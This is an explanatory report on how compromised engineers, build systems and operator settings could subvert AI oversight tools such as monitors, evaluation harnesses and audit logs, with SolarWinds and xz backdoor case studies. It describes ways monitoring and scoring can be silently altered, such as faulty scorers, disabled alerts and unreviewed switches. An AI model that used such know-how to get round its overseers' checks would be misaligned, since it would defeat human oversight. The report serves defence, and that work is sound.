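# Compromised Engineers and Devices as a Threat to AI Oversight Tools

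## AI oversight tools and who can change them

AI developers and the outside organisations that test their systems depend on software to monitor what a model does, measure what it can do, stop it, and record who used it. These oversight tools are ordinary programs that engineers write on laptops, partly using other people's code. Anyone who can change a tool can change what its users believe about the AI system it oversees. Besides the tool's engineers, this includes the administrators of the servers that build it, the suppliers of the outside code, and anyone who has secretly taken over an engineer's account.

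### Four kinds of tool

A monitoring system watches what an AI system does and raises alerts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs one over its own staff's use of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers automatic monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and separate monitoring of pull requests, the proposals through which changes enter a shared body of code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Claude models review the activity first, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report. A second stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach human researchers, so software determines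 which cases people judge.

An evaluation harness runs tests on a model, scores the answers and stores the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, maintains a widely used one called Inspect. According to its documentation, a test has three parts. A dataset holds the questions, each with a target answer or grading guidance. A solver puts each question to the model, perhaps over several turns or with tools. A scorer compares the output with the target, either by matching text or by having another model grade it. Inspect records everything in a log that researchers browse afterwards.

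AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect's main code. A contributor can only propose a change, which a maintainer (someone with authority to accept changes and publish releases) must approve. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, an evaluator that tests some models before their release, built its cloud platform on Inspect too. So a good deal of supposedly separate checking depends on the same code.

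There are fewer public examples of shutdown controls, the mechanisms for stopping a system that people often call kill switches. The closest example in METR's documentation is a setting in Middleman, the gateway that carries requests from METR's evaluations to the companies that host the models. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* explains that an administrator can mark a model "dead", after which the gateway refuses new requests for it. METR uses the setting to retire old models, and it blocks only requests sent through METR's own gateway. Developers sometimes withdraw a whole system. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that the company had taken down a popular internal model for further testing, even though this slowed its own work somewhat.

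An audit log records who did what and when, so that someone can check it later. METR's platform, Hawk, keeps several. According to METR's *Security* documentation page, one of them records every request to the platform with the user's identity, the action and the evaluation concerned. For calls to models, Hawk by default logs the user, the model and the amount of text, but not the text itself. The database log can show which person read which results, so METR wants only emergency-access accounts to be able to open it. The administrators of the surrounding cloud account must enforce that restriction, because Hawk cannot do so alone. Hawk keeps most of its own logs for 14 days unless an operator changes that setting.

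### From a laptop to a running tool

When an engineer at an evaluator corrects how a harness scores a certain kind of answer, the change goes through several steps before it affects a result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, lists the points where that process can go wrong.

A change to an oversight tool starts on the engineer's device. The device holds the draft of the change and usually some tokens, which are digital credentials that let their holder act as a given user or service. Whoever copies a token has the same powers as its owner until it expires or someone revokes it. The evaluator therefore trusts every program running on the engineer's machine as well as the engineer. Of one automated account, METR writes that anyone who can obtain its token can add any person to any of the access groups the account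 manages, and is "as powerful as an identity-provider admin for those groups". To limit this risk, METR makes those tokens expire after five minutes.

The engineer next submits the change to a shared repository, where a two-person approval rule requires a colleague to read and approve it. Security now also depends on how carefully the colleague reads and on the repository's administrators, who can change the rule. In one real incident described in SLSA, a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added code that redirected funds to the contractor. A second reader could have caught it. In another, an attacker broke into the code server of the programming language PHP and inserted two changes there. Review by a colleague offers little protection against that kind of attack. SLSA (2025) added a track for writing, reviewing and managing source code only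 in version 1.2, released in November 2025.

A build system then turns the approved source into the program that people run. Its administrators can alter the program without changing the source, as intruders did at the software company SolarWinds. The build also pulls in dependencies, the outside software that the program needs to run. Each dependency has its own engineers, laptops and build system, and the evaluator relies on all of these, mostly without knowing who the engineers are. A program's SLSA rating doesn't cover its dependencies, which need their own ratings.

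The same problem arises when an evaluation specifies the code it needs. A researcher can refer to outside code by a label, which the code's owner can later attach to different content, or by a 40-character identifier that permanently fixes the content. By default, Hawk launches the run in both cases but warns about movable labels. METR explains that operators can set it to refuse them. The lenient default is understandable because researchers change their own code constantly, but it means that two runs with the same settings may not be the same test.

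Code signing on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, binds each release file to an identity and to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches, and both PyPI and users can detect the change. The signature shows which identity issued the file, but a program built from bad source still gets a valid signature, as does one that a thief issues with a stolen signing identity. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and which build system produced the file, partly addresses this weakness. In one attack, someone used leaked credentials to replace a file that customers of the testing company Codecov downloaded. According to SLSA's analysis, an attestation would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build.

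Finally, an operator deploys the program and chooses its settings. This step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a setting can undo all the safeguards in earlier steps. METR documents a set of switches in Hawk that operators can flip without a code review, a new deployment or a restart, and the platform picks up the change in about ten seconds. One switch controls whether Hawk refuses movable labels, and another affects which kind of isolated environment contains the model under test. Fast switches are useful in an emergency, but they also mean that someone with a single operator's account can alter how the platform runs its tests without changing the reviewed code.

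METR has limited the power of administrators in at least one part of its gateway, Middleman. Administrators can change the address to which Middleman forwards a model's requests, which might in principle send a secret key to the wrong recipient. METR therefore keeps the list of permitted recipients in the deployment settings, which the administration tool cannot change.

### Malicious, careless and impersonated insiders

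An insider is anyone with authorised access. SLSA is based on the idea that software users should trust code they can inspect over individuals, who are "prone to mistakes, credential compromise, and sometimes malicious action". These are three different threats, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

Malicious insiders intend to do harm. *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), lists recruits of foreign intelligence services and people motivated by ideology or a grievance. It rates insider attacks on AI systems as moderately likely, but less likely than attacks by states. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They are also concerned about junior engineers, who work directly on the training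 systems and draw less notice. A malicious insider may also have spent years earning trust, like the maintainer who put a backdoor into xz, a widely used compression tool.

A careless insider can weaken oversight by mistake. The largest public example at an AI company was a mistake, not an attack, involving a safety filter, which is closely related to the monitoring system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left those filters off for eleven months on exchanges with its contractors. Anthropic evidently takes the risk of such mistakes seriously, because it is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

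The third person is honest, and may be careful as well, but somebody else controls their device or account. This case is the awkward one for an audit log. The entries carry the engineer's name, the engineer's usual permissions and perhaps the engineer's usual machine, and a reader of the log cannot tell from them whether the engineer or an intruder did the work. (Banerjee and Aarne's categories do not quite fit this person. Their insider is an employee who chooses to act, while the engineers with stolen credentials in their opening scenario appear as victims of a foreign state.)

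Background checks and the threat of prosecution may deter a malicious employee, but they don't protect against a stolen token. Strong login checks make credential theft harder but don't stop an employee who misuses their own access. Two-person approval can address these threats if the second person reviews the change carefully and the same intruder doesn't control both accounts.

A single incident can involve both a careless insider and outside attackers. METR (2026) describes how, in March of that year, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine and put a control panel for them on the web behind a login. The researcher had used AI to write the panel with little checking, and a flaw silently switched the login off. Outsiders found the machine, took a key that gave access to publicly available models, and spent three weeks using up about $600,000 worth of credits under METR's name.

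METR says it did not notice because its staff were used to huge volumes of requests and to spurious errors, a usage display left out some of the relevant data, and no bill arrived, since the developer had given METR the credits for free. Hawk's default retention is 14 days, so an operator who kept the default and noticed an intruder on a Hawk system only after three weeks would already have lost the first week of the record.

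### Why guarding the weights does not make a test result true

Security specialists divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has changed software or data without authorisation, and availability means that a system works when people need it.

Much of the public discussion of security at AI companies concerns a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND has set out security levels for protecting them. But even keeping the weights completely confidential would not protect the oversight tools. For example, if a model gives dangerous answers to 30 out of 100 questions and a faulty scorer counts 25 of those answers as harmless, the log will show only 5 dangerous answers, even though no one has stolen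 or altered the weights. Similarly, if someone has changed the rule that triggers an alert, the absence of an alert no longer means that nothing happened.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking the weights for tampering by comparing the model in service with a reference fingerprint. This can establish that the model people use is the one the evaluator tested, but not that the evaluator's software read the answers correctly.

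Stuxnet is a well-known industrial precedent for machine readings that don't match what the machines are doing. The malware, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by changing how they ran. Banerjee recounts in an essay on the same subject that the operators saw normal readings while this happened.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets "insufficient attention" from government and industry. They say that companies have a market incentive to protect availability, since they lose revenue and customers in an outage, and that RAND's work at least addresses confidentiality. By their account, no equivalent framework maps the threats to integrity or defines levels of protection. Their claim about attention is an informed judgement (they do not compare budgets or staff, for instance), but the missing framework is fair evidence for it.

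The claim needs some care when applied to oversight tools, because the report focuses on models and their training data. It ranks data poisoning attacks highest, and its main real-world example is a security researcher who planted text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a model. The researcher needed no access to DeepSeek's engineers. The report does not cover tampering with training infrastructure to slow a developer down. The closest thing to an oversight tool that it discusses is software that filters poisoned material out of training data. An attacker might swap such a filter for a worse one, or interfere with its development so that it never works well. The report recommends guarding against this by having more than one person approve each update, keeping tamper-resistant audit logs, and having staff occasionally plant samples that a working filter should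 catch.

All three measures would work for a monitoring system or a harness with little change. Planted samples look especially useful because they test the tool as it runs, without relying on anyone's account of how it was put in place.

Unlike models, oversight tools are conventional software, so the missing framework is less of an excuse. SLSA already focuses mainly on integrity, and a developer could apply it to a monitoring system now. The argument that markets take care of availability also seems to fail for oversight tools. Customers complain within minutes when a chatbot goes down, but when the filter behind it goes down, the chatbot works as well as before, perhaps slightly better, and the outage can go unnoticed for eleven months.

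### What is documented and what is inferred

Publicly reported incidents at AI companies and evaluators include stolen credentials, attempted intrusions and mistakes. Besides the theft in March, METR reports a sustained campaign in May 2026 in which attackers probed its public systems and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. During the same weeks, METR accidentally exposed a route to unpublished evaluation data, which an independent researcher found and reported. METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident, and it reports no change to any of its tools. Attackers have also compromised employee devices at OpenAI, and insiders have made unauthorised changes at ByteDance and xAI.

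The sources cited here report no confirmed case in which someone subverted an AI oversight tool through the engineers who build it. This is limited evidence that none has occurred. Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage in general are reluctant to publicise it, and that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about. A subverted monitoring system would also be particularly unreliable for detecting its own subversion.

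The recorded motives also suggest theft rather than tampering. According to METR, the attackers in May seemed to want money, and possibly access to the most advanced models. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals gain little from corrupting an AI system when they could steal one. But a thief who takes an engineer's token can usually do whatever the engineer could, including edit the code.

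The case for worrying about oversight tools therefore rests largely on inference from other software, from finance and from industrial plants. The inference is strong on the path of attack, because a monitoring system for AI agents passes through the same sort of laptop, review, build and signature as one for office networks, and attackers have already used each of those steps. It is weaker on incentives, because a tool that one company builds for itself offers far fewer victims than a product with thousands of customers, so fewer attackers may bother with it. Such a tool also has far fewer outsiders looking at it, so a compromise may take longer to notice. In March, METR took three weeks to notice $600,000 of somebody else's usage.

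## SolarWinds: a monitoring product altered during its build

SolarWinds sells software that IT staff use to run their networks. Its Orion platform monitors servers and other devices and shows staff how well the equipment is working. In 2020 intruders altered Orion inside the company's build system, and SolarWinds sent the altered product to its customers as a routine update. The source code its engineers wrote and stored was clean throughout. The case is closely relevant to AI oversight because Orion was itself a monitoring tool.

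### What Orion could reach

Many Fortune 500 companies and a large part of the US government managed their internal networks with Orion, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2021). A product like Orion has to connect to the machines it monitors, and it often stores credentials for them. Because it contacts those machines all day, one more connection from the Orion server to another machine attracts little attention.

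People also tend to use a monitoring product in investigations without investigating the product itself. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that Orion was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". FireEye ran Orion too, and its investigators looked there last.

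### From first access to discovery

SolarWinds' first published timeline of the attack, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021), began in September 2019. Some months later, the company reported that the intruders had stolen credentials and had been inside its development environment and email for at least nine months before October 2019, so they must have arrived by about January of that year. SolarWinds doesn't know exactly when or how they got in. It thinks they most likely exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, guessed passwords, or tricked an employee.

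In October 2019 the intruders put harmless code into an Orion release, apparently to test whether a change made during the build would reach the finished product. It did, and nobody noticed. They had the final version of their tool in place by 20 February 2020, and the Orion releases that SolarWinds issued between March and June contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the customer's network. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds's systems, but customers who had installed an altered release still had the backdoor.

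SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that it thinks may have been related to the attack. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause of the suspicious activity. The second case, in November 2020, didn't uncover the cause either.

FireEye's discovery began late that month with a security alert. As *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) recounts, an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People do this whenever they buy a new phone, so the alert would have been easy to dismiss, but FireEye investigated and established that the employee hadn't registered the phone. More than 100 staff then worked on the intrusion almost around the clock, and exhausted nearly every lead without learning how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace they had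 was on a SolarWinds server, so they took the Orion software apart. The update held 18,000 files, and Mandia told the senators that his staff had over a million lines of low-level code to deal with before they found the implant.

FireEye reported its findings to SolarWinds on 12 December 2020 and published them the next day. It also found a condition that would stop the malicious code from running, and worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to create that condition. This did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network. No law required FireEye to disclose its own breach, and the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, wondered whether everyone would still have been unaware of the attack if FireEye had kept quiet.

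The investigation began because FireEye noticed what the intruders did after using the backdoor, not because of any check on Orion itself. FireEye noticed this activity by following up a kind of alert that is usually harmless.

### How many customers it affected

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered release, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. Some customers never installed the download. Others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. For the rest, SolarWinds inferred from a sample of internet address lookups that only a very small proportion of the servers had communicated with the attackers.

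The company has an interest in reporting a low number, but other counts are similar. Mandia gave the senators Microsoft's figure of about 60 victim organisations and the government's figure of about 100. CyberScoop gives the total as nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. These totals don't cover quite the same victims because, as Warner pointed out, some of the organisations breached in the wider campaign did not use SolarWinds products.

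Investigators found further malware from the operation at the US Departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury. Where the intruders went further, they took credentials first, then emails and documents, and in some cases source code. They also took tools that FireEye used to test its customers' security. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) records that the US and UK governments attributed the operation in April 2021 to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

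### Clean source and a valid signature

SolarWinds hired the security company CrowdStrike to help find out how the code had got in. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the intruders had put a tool on the build system that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and restored the original after the build ran. The intruders took great care not to cause errors, because a failed build would have prompted engineers to investigate.

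A reviewer could therefore have read every line in SolarWinds's repository, before or after the attack, without finding anything wrong. Two-person approval would not have helped, because nobody submitted a change for approval. Even the copy of the file on the build machine was correct again once the build finished.

SolarWinds then signed the product as usual. Because the tampering came before the signing, the signature was valid, and customers who checked it could easily mistake it for proof that the update was safe. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, considered this the most insidious part of the operation, because security professionals advise everyone to verify updates and install them promptly. Orion customers who followed that advice in the spring of 2020 were more exposed to this attack than those who ignored it.

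The risk to oversight tools depends partly on how widely the method would work. SolarWinds warned that its build process was common throughout the industry. SolarWinds had an interest in appearing typical, but Mandia, whose company was a victim, made a similar point to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He considered an attack on the build process more "portable" than one on a single company's source code.

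### Building the same source twice

The defence against this attack is to build the product more than once and compare the results, which requires the build to be reproducible. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, a 2025 paper, defines a build as reproducible if the same source code and dependencies, including the build tools, always produce a file that is identical down to the last bit. Anyone with that code and those dependencies can then repeat the build and compare the files' fingerprints.

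Suppose a company is about to release a new version of a monitoring system. It builds the program on its main build server (A) and again on a separate server (B) that different people administer. The fingerprints in this example are shortened to four characters, though real ones are much longer.

| What happened | Fingerprint from A | Fingerprint from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match, and the program is sound |
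| An intruder altered the build on A | b904 | 7c1e | Mismatch, which exposes the tampering |
| The build writes the current time into the file | 52d0 | e83a | Mismatch, although nobody tampered |
| A and B use the same corrupted compiler | 91fa | 91fa | Match, although the program is unsafe |
| The source code itself is malicious | 3d67 | 3d67 | Match, although the program is unsafe |

The second row is the SolarWinds case. When two builds don't match, a third will usually show which one is wrong. If the third also gives 7c1e, the company should suspect A. Engineers can then compare the two files and start with the places where they differ, which is far less work than FireEye had to do. If SolarWinds had made this comparison in 2019, and the intruders had controlled only one of the build systems, the company would probably have caught the harmless rehearsal in October, months before any customer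 received the backdoor.

False alarms like the one in the third row are the main practical obstacle. *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring reproducibility, lists time stamps, compilers that behave slightly differently from run to run, and differences between file systems among the causes. Another common problem, according to *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026), is that the person repeating the build starts from the wrong version of the source. Many commercial builds are not reproducible at all, and *Kettle* (2026) points out that one component that varies is enough to prevent the whole product from matching. It is easier at first to accept some differences and explain each one, but someone then has to judge whether each explanation is innocent, and people who see a mismatch every week will probably stop looking closely.

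The fourth row concerns the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. Most compilers are written in the language they compile, so people normally build a new version with an older one, and a corrupted compiler can corrupt the versions built with it. Diverse double-compiling can expose this. An engineer builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the final file with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and the builds are reproducible, the two should be identical. The method only works if the second compiler doesn't contain the same corruption.

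No amount of rebuilding helps with the fifth row. If an engineer puts harmful code into the source, every server will faithfully build a harmful program. Reviewing the source and repeating the build therefore cover different steps, and neither can stand in for the other. (Provenance attestations have a similar gap: a build system that an intruder controls can produce a truthful statement about where the source came from and still add something to the product.)

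Members of the community behind Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015, five years before the SolarWinds attack was discovered. The attack made reproducible builds more popular, but *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), a study of why developers do or don't adopt them, found that much of the software industry still considered them out of reach for most projects. Reproducible builds also protect users only if somebody repeats the builds and warns them about mismatches, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) reports that very few independent verifiers do this.

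### What SolarWinds changed

SolarWinds began comparing builds within weeks of the attack's discovery. Its white paper *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) dates the first step to the Orion release of 25 January 2021, when the company started tracing the finished program back to the source files and comparing fingerprints. By about May it was building its software in three separate environments, each with different user credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to repeat the attack in all three, and access to one should give no access to the others.

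It then redesigned the whole system. A SolarWinds article with the same title as the white paper describes build machines that exist only for the length of a task, so that an intruder cannot remain on them. Each step produces a signed record. The company stores these records in a database designed to prevent changes and checks them before release. Work from the main environment goes to a second one, which has no internet connection and which only a few staff can use. A third scans the product for security problems. SolarWinds also changed how it compiles its products to make the output reproducible.

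These measures address the attack well. The short-lived machines would have made it hard to keep a tool in place until the next build, and separate credentials are important because the intruders began by stealing credentials. The separation still depends on how well the company administers it, because someone who can reconfigure all three environments doesn't need to break into each one. Customers also have to take much of this on trust, because they are relying on SolarWinds's own descriptions and cannot repeat the build themselves without Orion's source code, which is not public. In July 2023 SolarWinds (2023) announced that the system met or exceeded the secure development guidance of NIST, the US standards institute, but this was also the company's own assessment.

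### The regulator's case

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023 for fraud and internal control failures. The SEC (2023) alleged that, from the company's stock market listing in October 2018, they had overstated its security practices and disclosed only generic risks when they knew of specific weaknesses.

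Much of the evidence the SEC publicised came from inside SolarWinds. In 2018 an engineer warned in a presentation that the company's remote access setup was "not very secure" and that someone who exploited it could do more or less anything undetected until it was too late. In June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, Brown wrote that it was "very concerning" that the attacker might be seeking to use Orion in larger attacks. The SEC also said that SolarWinds's first disclosure of the attack, on 14 December 2020, was incomplete. The company's share price fell about 25 percent over the two days after the disclosure and about 35 percent by the end of the month.

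In July 2024 the court dismissed part of the SEC's case and let the rest proceed. A year later the parties told the court that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, according to *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), a commentary by the law firm McGuireWoods. On 20 November 2025 the SEC instead dropped the case against both defendants "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs.

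The SEC gave little explanation for its decision. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), calls the decision an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. The internal warnings therefore remain untested allegations, which the SEC selected to support its side, and the outcome does not establish whether the company did anything wrong. It is also a weak precedent for using the courts to make suppliers protect their build systems. The complaint was mainly about what SolarWinds had told investors, and a supplier can have a poor build system and still describe it honestly.

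### The reviewed code and the running code

Suppose an AI developer's monitoring system has a rule that raises an alert when an agent tries to use credentials without permission. Two engineers read the rule in the repository and approve it, and an outside auditor later reads it there too. The program that monitors the agents is produced by the build system, however, and if someone altered it there, the auditor's report will correctly describe the code in the repository but not the program that is running.

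An auditor who wants to rely on a source review should therefore ask for the fingerprint of the program in service and compare it with that of a build made from the reviewed source on a machine that the usual administrators do not control. AI developers can do this more easily than Orion's customers could, because they have the source of the tools they write themselves. They may find it harder to provide separate administrators for the second machine. In a small team the same two or three people often run everything, so an intruder who steals one person's credentials may be able to alter both builds.

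A developer needs both the comparison and the planted samples that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for data filters. The SolarWinds intruders added a backdoor but, as far as the published accounts show, left Orion's ordinary monitoring alone, so a customer who tested whether Orion still reported a failing server would have found that it did. Only a comparison of the files would have revealed the change. If an operator has switched off an alert in the settings, however, the fingerprints will still match, but a planted sample should reveal the missing alert.

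There is no sign that the intruders falsified what Orion showed its users. They wanted a way into networks, and a monitoring product offered a very good one. The case shows that someone can alter a monitoring tool without source review or a signature check revealing it, but not that anyone has used this to hide what a monitored system was doing.

The attack does weaken the reassuring argument that a tool built for a single company offers too few victims to be worth attacking. The SVR spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before the backdoor went out, and then pursued fewer than one in 180 of the customers who downloaded it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that his company's engineers estimated that at least 1,000 people had worked on the operation. They guessed that figure from the amount of engineering they saw, but even a fraction of it would be a large investment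 in about a hundred targets. A state that wanted to get at one AI developer might well consider that single target worth the effort, and a tool built only for that developer would have no other customers who might notice the change. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered version of Orion, and it still took about nine months for one of them to find the backdoor.

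## xz: a trusted maintainer who inserted a backdoor

The person who put a backdoor into xz in 2024 was one of the project's two maintainers and had permission to change the source, edit the tests and publish releases, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had to hide from the company's engineers. The maintainer, who used the name "Jia Tan", had earned that permission through well over a year of useful work. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

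xz compresses files, and most versions of Linux include it. *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, a commentary on the case, describes it as the work of one volunteer, Lasse Collin, who had run the project since 2009. It was valuable to an attacker because of what depended on it. Administrators log in to distant servers with a program called OpenSSH, which does not itself use xz. Debian and several other Linux distributions (ready-to-use packages of Linux and other software) modify OpenSSH so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and systemd used xz. Code from a compression library therefore ran inside the program that decides who may log in. The backdoor would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on such a server without logging in.

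### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Much of the story is on record because the project held most of its discussions on a public mailing list. The programmer Russ Cox compiled a chronology in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, Tan sent a first patch, or proposed change, which was a settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Collin first accepted one in February 2022. The early patches look harmless even in retrospect.

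The complaints started that April, when someone using the name Jigar Kumar objected that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan might take a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems, and that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Kumar next wrote, "Right now you choke your repo." Ens expressed sympathy and then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By 29 June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

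Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Their email addresses have not been found anywhere else, even in leaked data. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* also finds similar spelling and grammar mistakes in their messages and Tan's. In 2022, though, they would have looked like impatient users, who are common in volunteer projects.

According to Cox, Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release on 18 March 2023. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates the first release to December 2022. It classifies every line Tan changed and finds that most of the work was in documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. Tan also competently reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and announced releases. Collin's duties passed to Tan one by one, and Tan's address replaced his as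 the contact for bug reports.

### Two changes to the tests

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that tests open source programs with odd and malformed input and reports what breaks. Two days after the March release, Tan arranged to receive its reports on xz. In June 2023 a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a feature to xz as a small speed improvement, and the backdoor later relied on it. In July Tan had OSS-Fuzz switch off that feature during its tests, claiming that the feature clashed with one of the service's error checks.

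The clash may have been real. Cox writes that the July change "may well be innocuous on its own", and he does not claim that OSS-Fuzz would otherwise have caught the backdoor. But the arrangement would have been bad even if Tan had been honest, because the service let the person whose code it was testing narrow the test and sent that same person the results.

The other change was to the project's own test files. Developers test a compression library on damaged and unusual files. According to project notes written long before Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand and had no readable source, so reviewers expected to find meaningless data there. On 23 February 2024, Tan added test files that contained most of the backdoor. (Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious change a month earlier.) Freund (2024) later pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server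 compromise* that no test in the first altered release used these files. A simple script that lists unused test files might have drawn attention to them.

The files did nothing by themselves. The code that activated them was in the release archive, the bundle that distributions download, but not in the public repository. Tan assembled the archive and published it on 24 February as version 5.6.0. Release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself. Collin confirmed on Tukaani, the project's website, that Tan created and signed both altered releases, so the signatures were genuine.

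### Warnings that reached the wrong person

On 4 March Red Hat, a company that produces Linux distributions, began to see memory errors in xz. Valgrind, a checking tool, reported the errors, which pointed to where the backdoor started. Red Hat's tests were an independent check because Tan had no control over them, and they detected a real problem. But Tan, as maintainer, was responsible for explaining the errors. Tan published a fix that was only a distraction, then quietly replaced the hidden files with versions that no longer caused the errors. The new files were released in version 5.6.1 on 9 March.

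The errors then became an argument for installing the backdoor. On 25 March, after nine months of silence, Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Two more unknown accounts supported the request, saying they too had seen Valgrind errors and wanted the fix. When a Debian contributor objected to Jansen's approach, one of the accounts replied that fixing the errors mattered more than a "policy debate". Debian updated to 5.6.1 on 27 March.

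Cox reports a security researcher's speculation that a change to systemd led Tan to speed up the attack. On 29 February a developer proposed, for unrelated reasons, that systemd stop loading xz automatically, and the project accepted the change five days later. The attack would have failed once distributions adopted it.

### How Andres Freund found the backdoor

In a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, described how he found the backdoor. He was measuring very small performance differences and wanted little else running on the machine. He noticed that the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on attempts that failed immediately because the username was wrong. He traced the activity to xz's library, then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated database tests a few weeks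 earlier. His account differs slightly from the common one, in which he noticed that his logins were slow.

He timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, almost five weeks after the first altered release. He wrote that finding the backdoor had "really required a lot of coincidences."

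The backdoor was discovered partly by luck. If Freund had been running an ordinary stable version of Debian, or doing work in which a half-second delay didn't matter, the backdoor would probably have gone into the next round of stable releases. The delay was also a flaw in the attacker's work, and the next attacker may not make the same mistake. But the automated test that Freund remembered was there on purpose, and so was the pre-release stage at which Debian lets people try new software before everyone gets it. An organisation can set up both of those. It can't guarantee that an engineer will be curious about something odd, but it can give engineers time to investigate.

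By then, the altered versions had reached Fedora, Debian, openSUSE, Arch Linux and Kali Linux, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, though Freund noted that they were mostly in pre-release versions of these distributions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. The harm was mostly the extra work it caused. Debian halted its builds and reinstalled its build machines in case they were infected. Collin reviewed almost three years of Tan's contributions, found eight malicious changes, and published clean releases on 29 May. GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended Collin's account along with Tan's for several days. It also disabled the repository, which made it harder for outsiders to study what had happened.

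### Who Jia Tan was

Fortune (2024) called the operation "probably state-sponsored", and the patience it took makes that plausible. FOSS Force (2026) reported in July that the developer's identity was still unknown.

Securelist sets out three explanations. A small team may have run the whole operation for three years, or one person may have played all the parts. Or Tan may have been a volunteer who earned the position honestly and was manipulated by others into the attack in early 2024. The malicious changes came at hours when Tan had not usually worked, which could mean that someone else was using the account or that Tan was rushed. Freund thought it less likely that an intruder had taken over the committer's machine, because the committer had been discussing the false fixes on several mailing lists.

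These explanations call for different defences. An identity check in 2022 might have exposed an invented person, but it would not have stopped a real one who changed sides or came under pressure two years later. Collin could not have told these cases apart, and even with all the records, Przymus and Durieux still consider Tan's behaviour hard to distinguish from that of a skilled enthusiast. A project is therefore better off with checks that work whoever the maintainer turns out to be.

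### Checks that the author cannot alter

A test is independent of the code's author only if someone else decides what it covers, runs it, receives the results, and decides what a failure means. Someone other than Tan ran OSS-Fuzz, but Tan could limit its coverage and received its reports. Red Hat chose its own tests, ran them, and saw the results, but Tan explained the failure.

The same principle applies to releases. Someone other than the maintainer, or an automated service the maintainer cannot reconfigure, can assemble the release from the repository and compare it with the archive the maintainer published. The comparison SolarWinds adopted, between separate builds, might not have exposed the xz backdoor, because two builds from Tan's archive could have matched.

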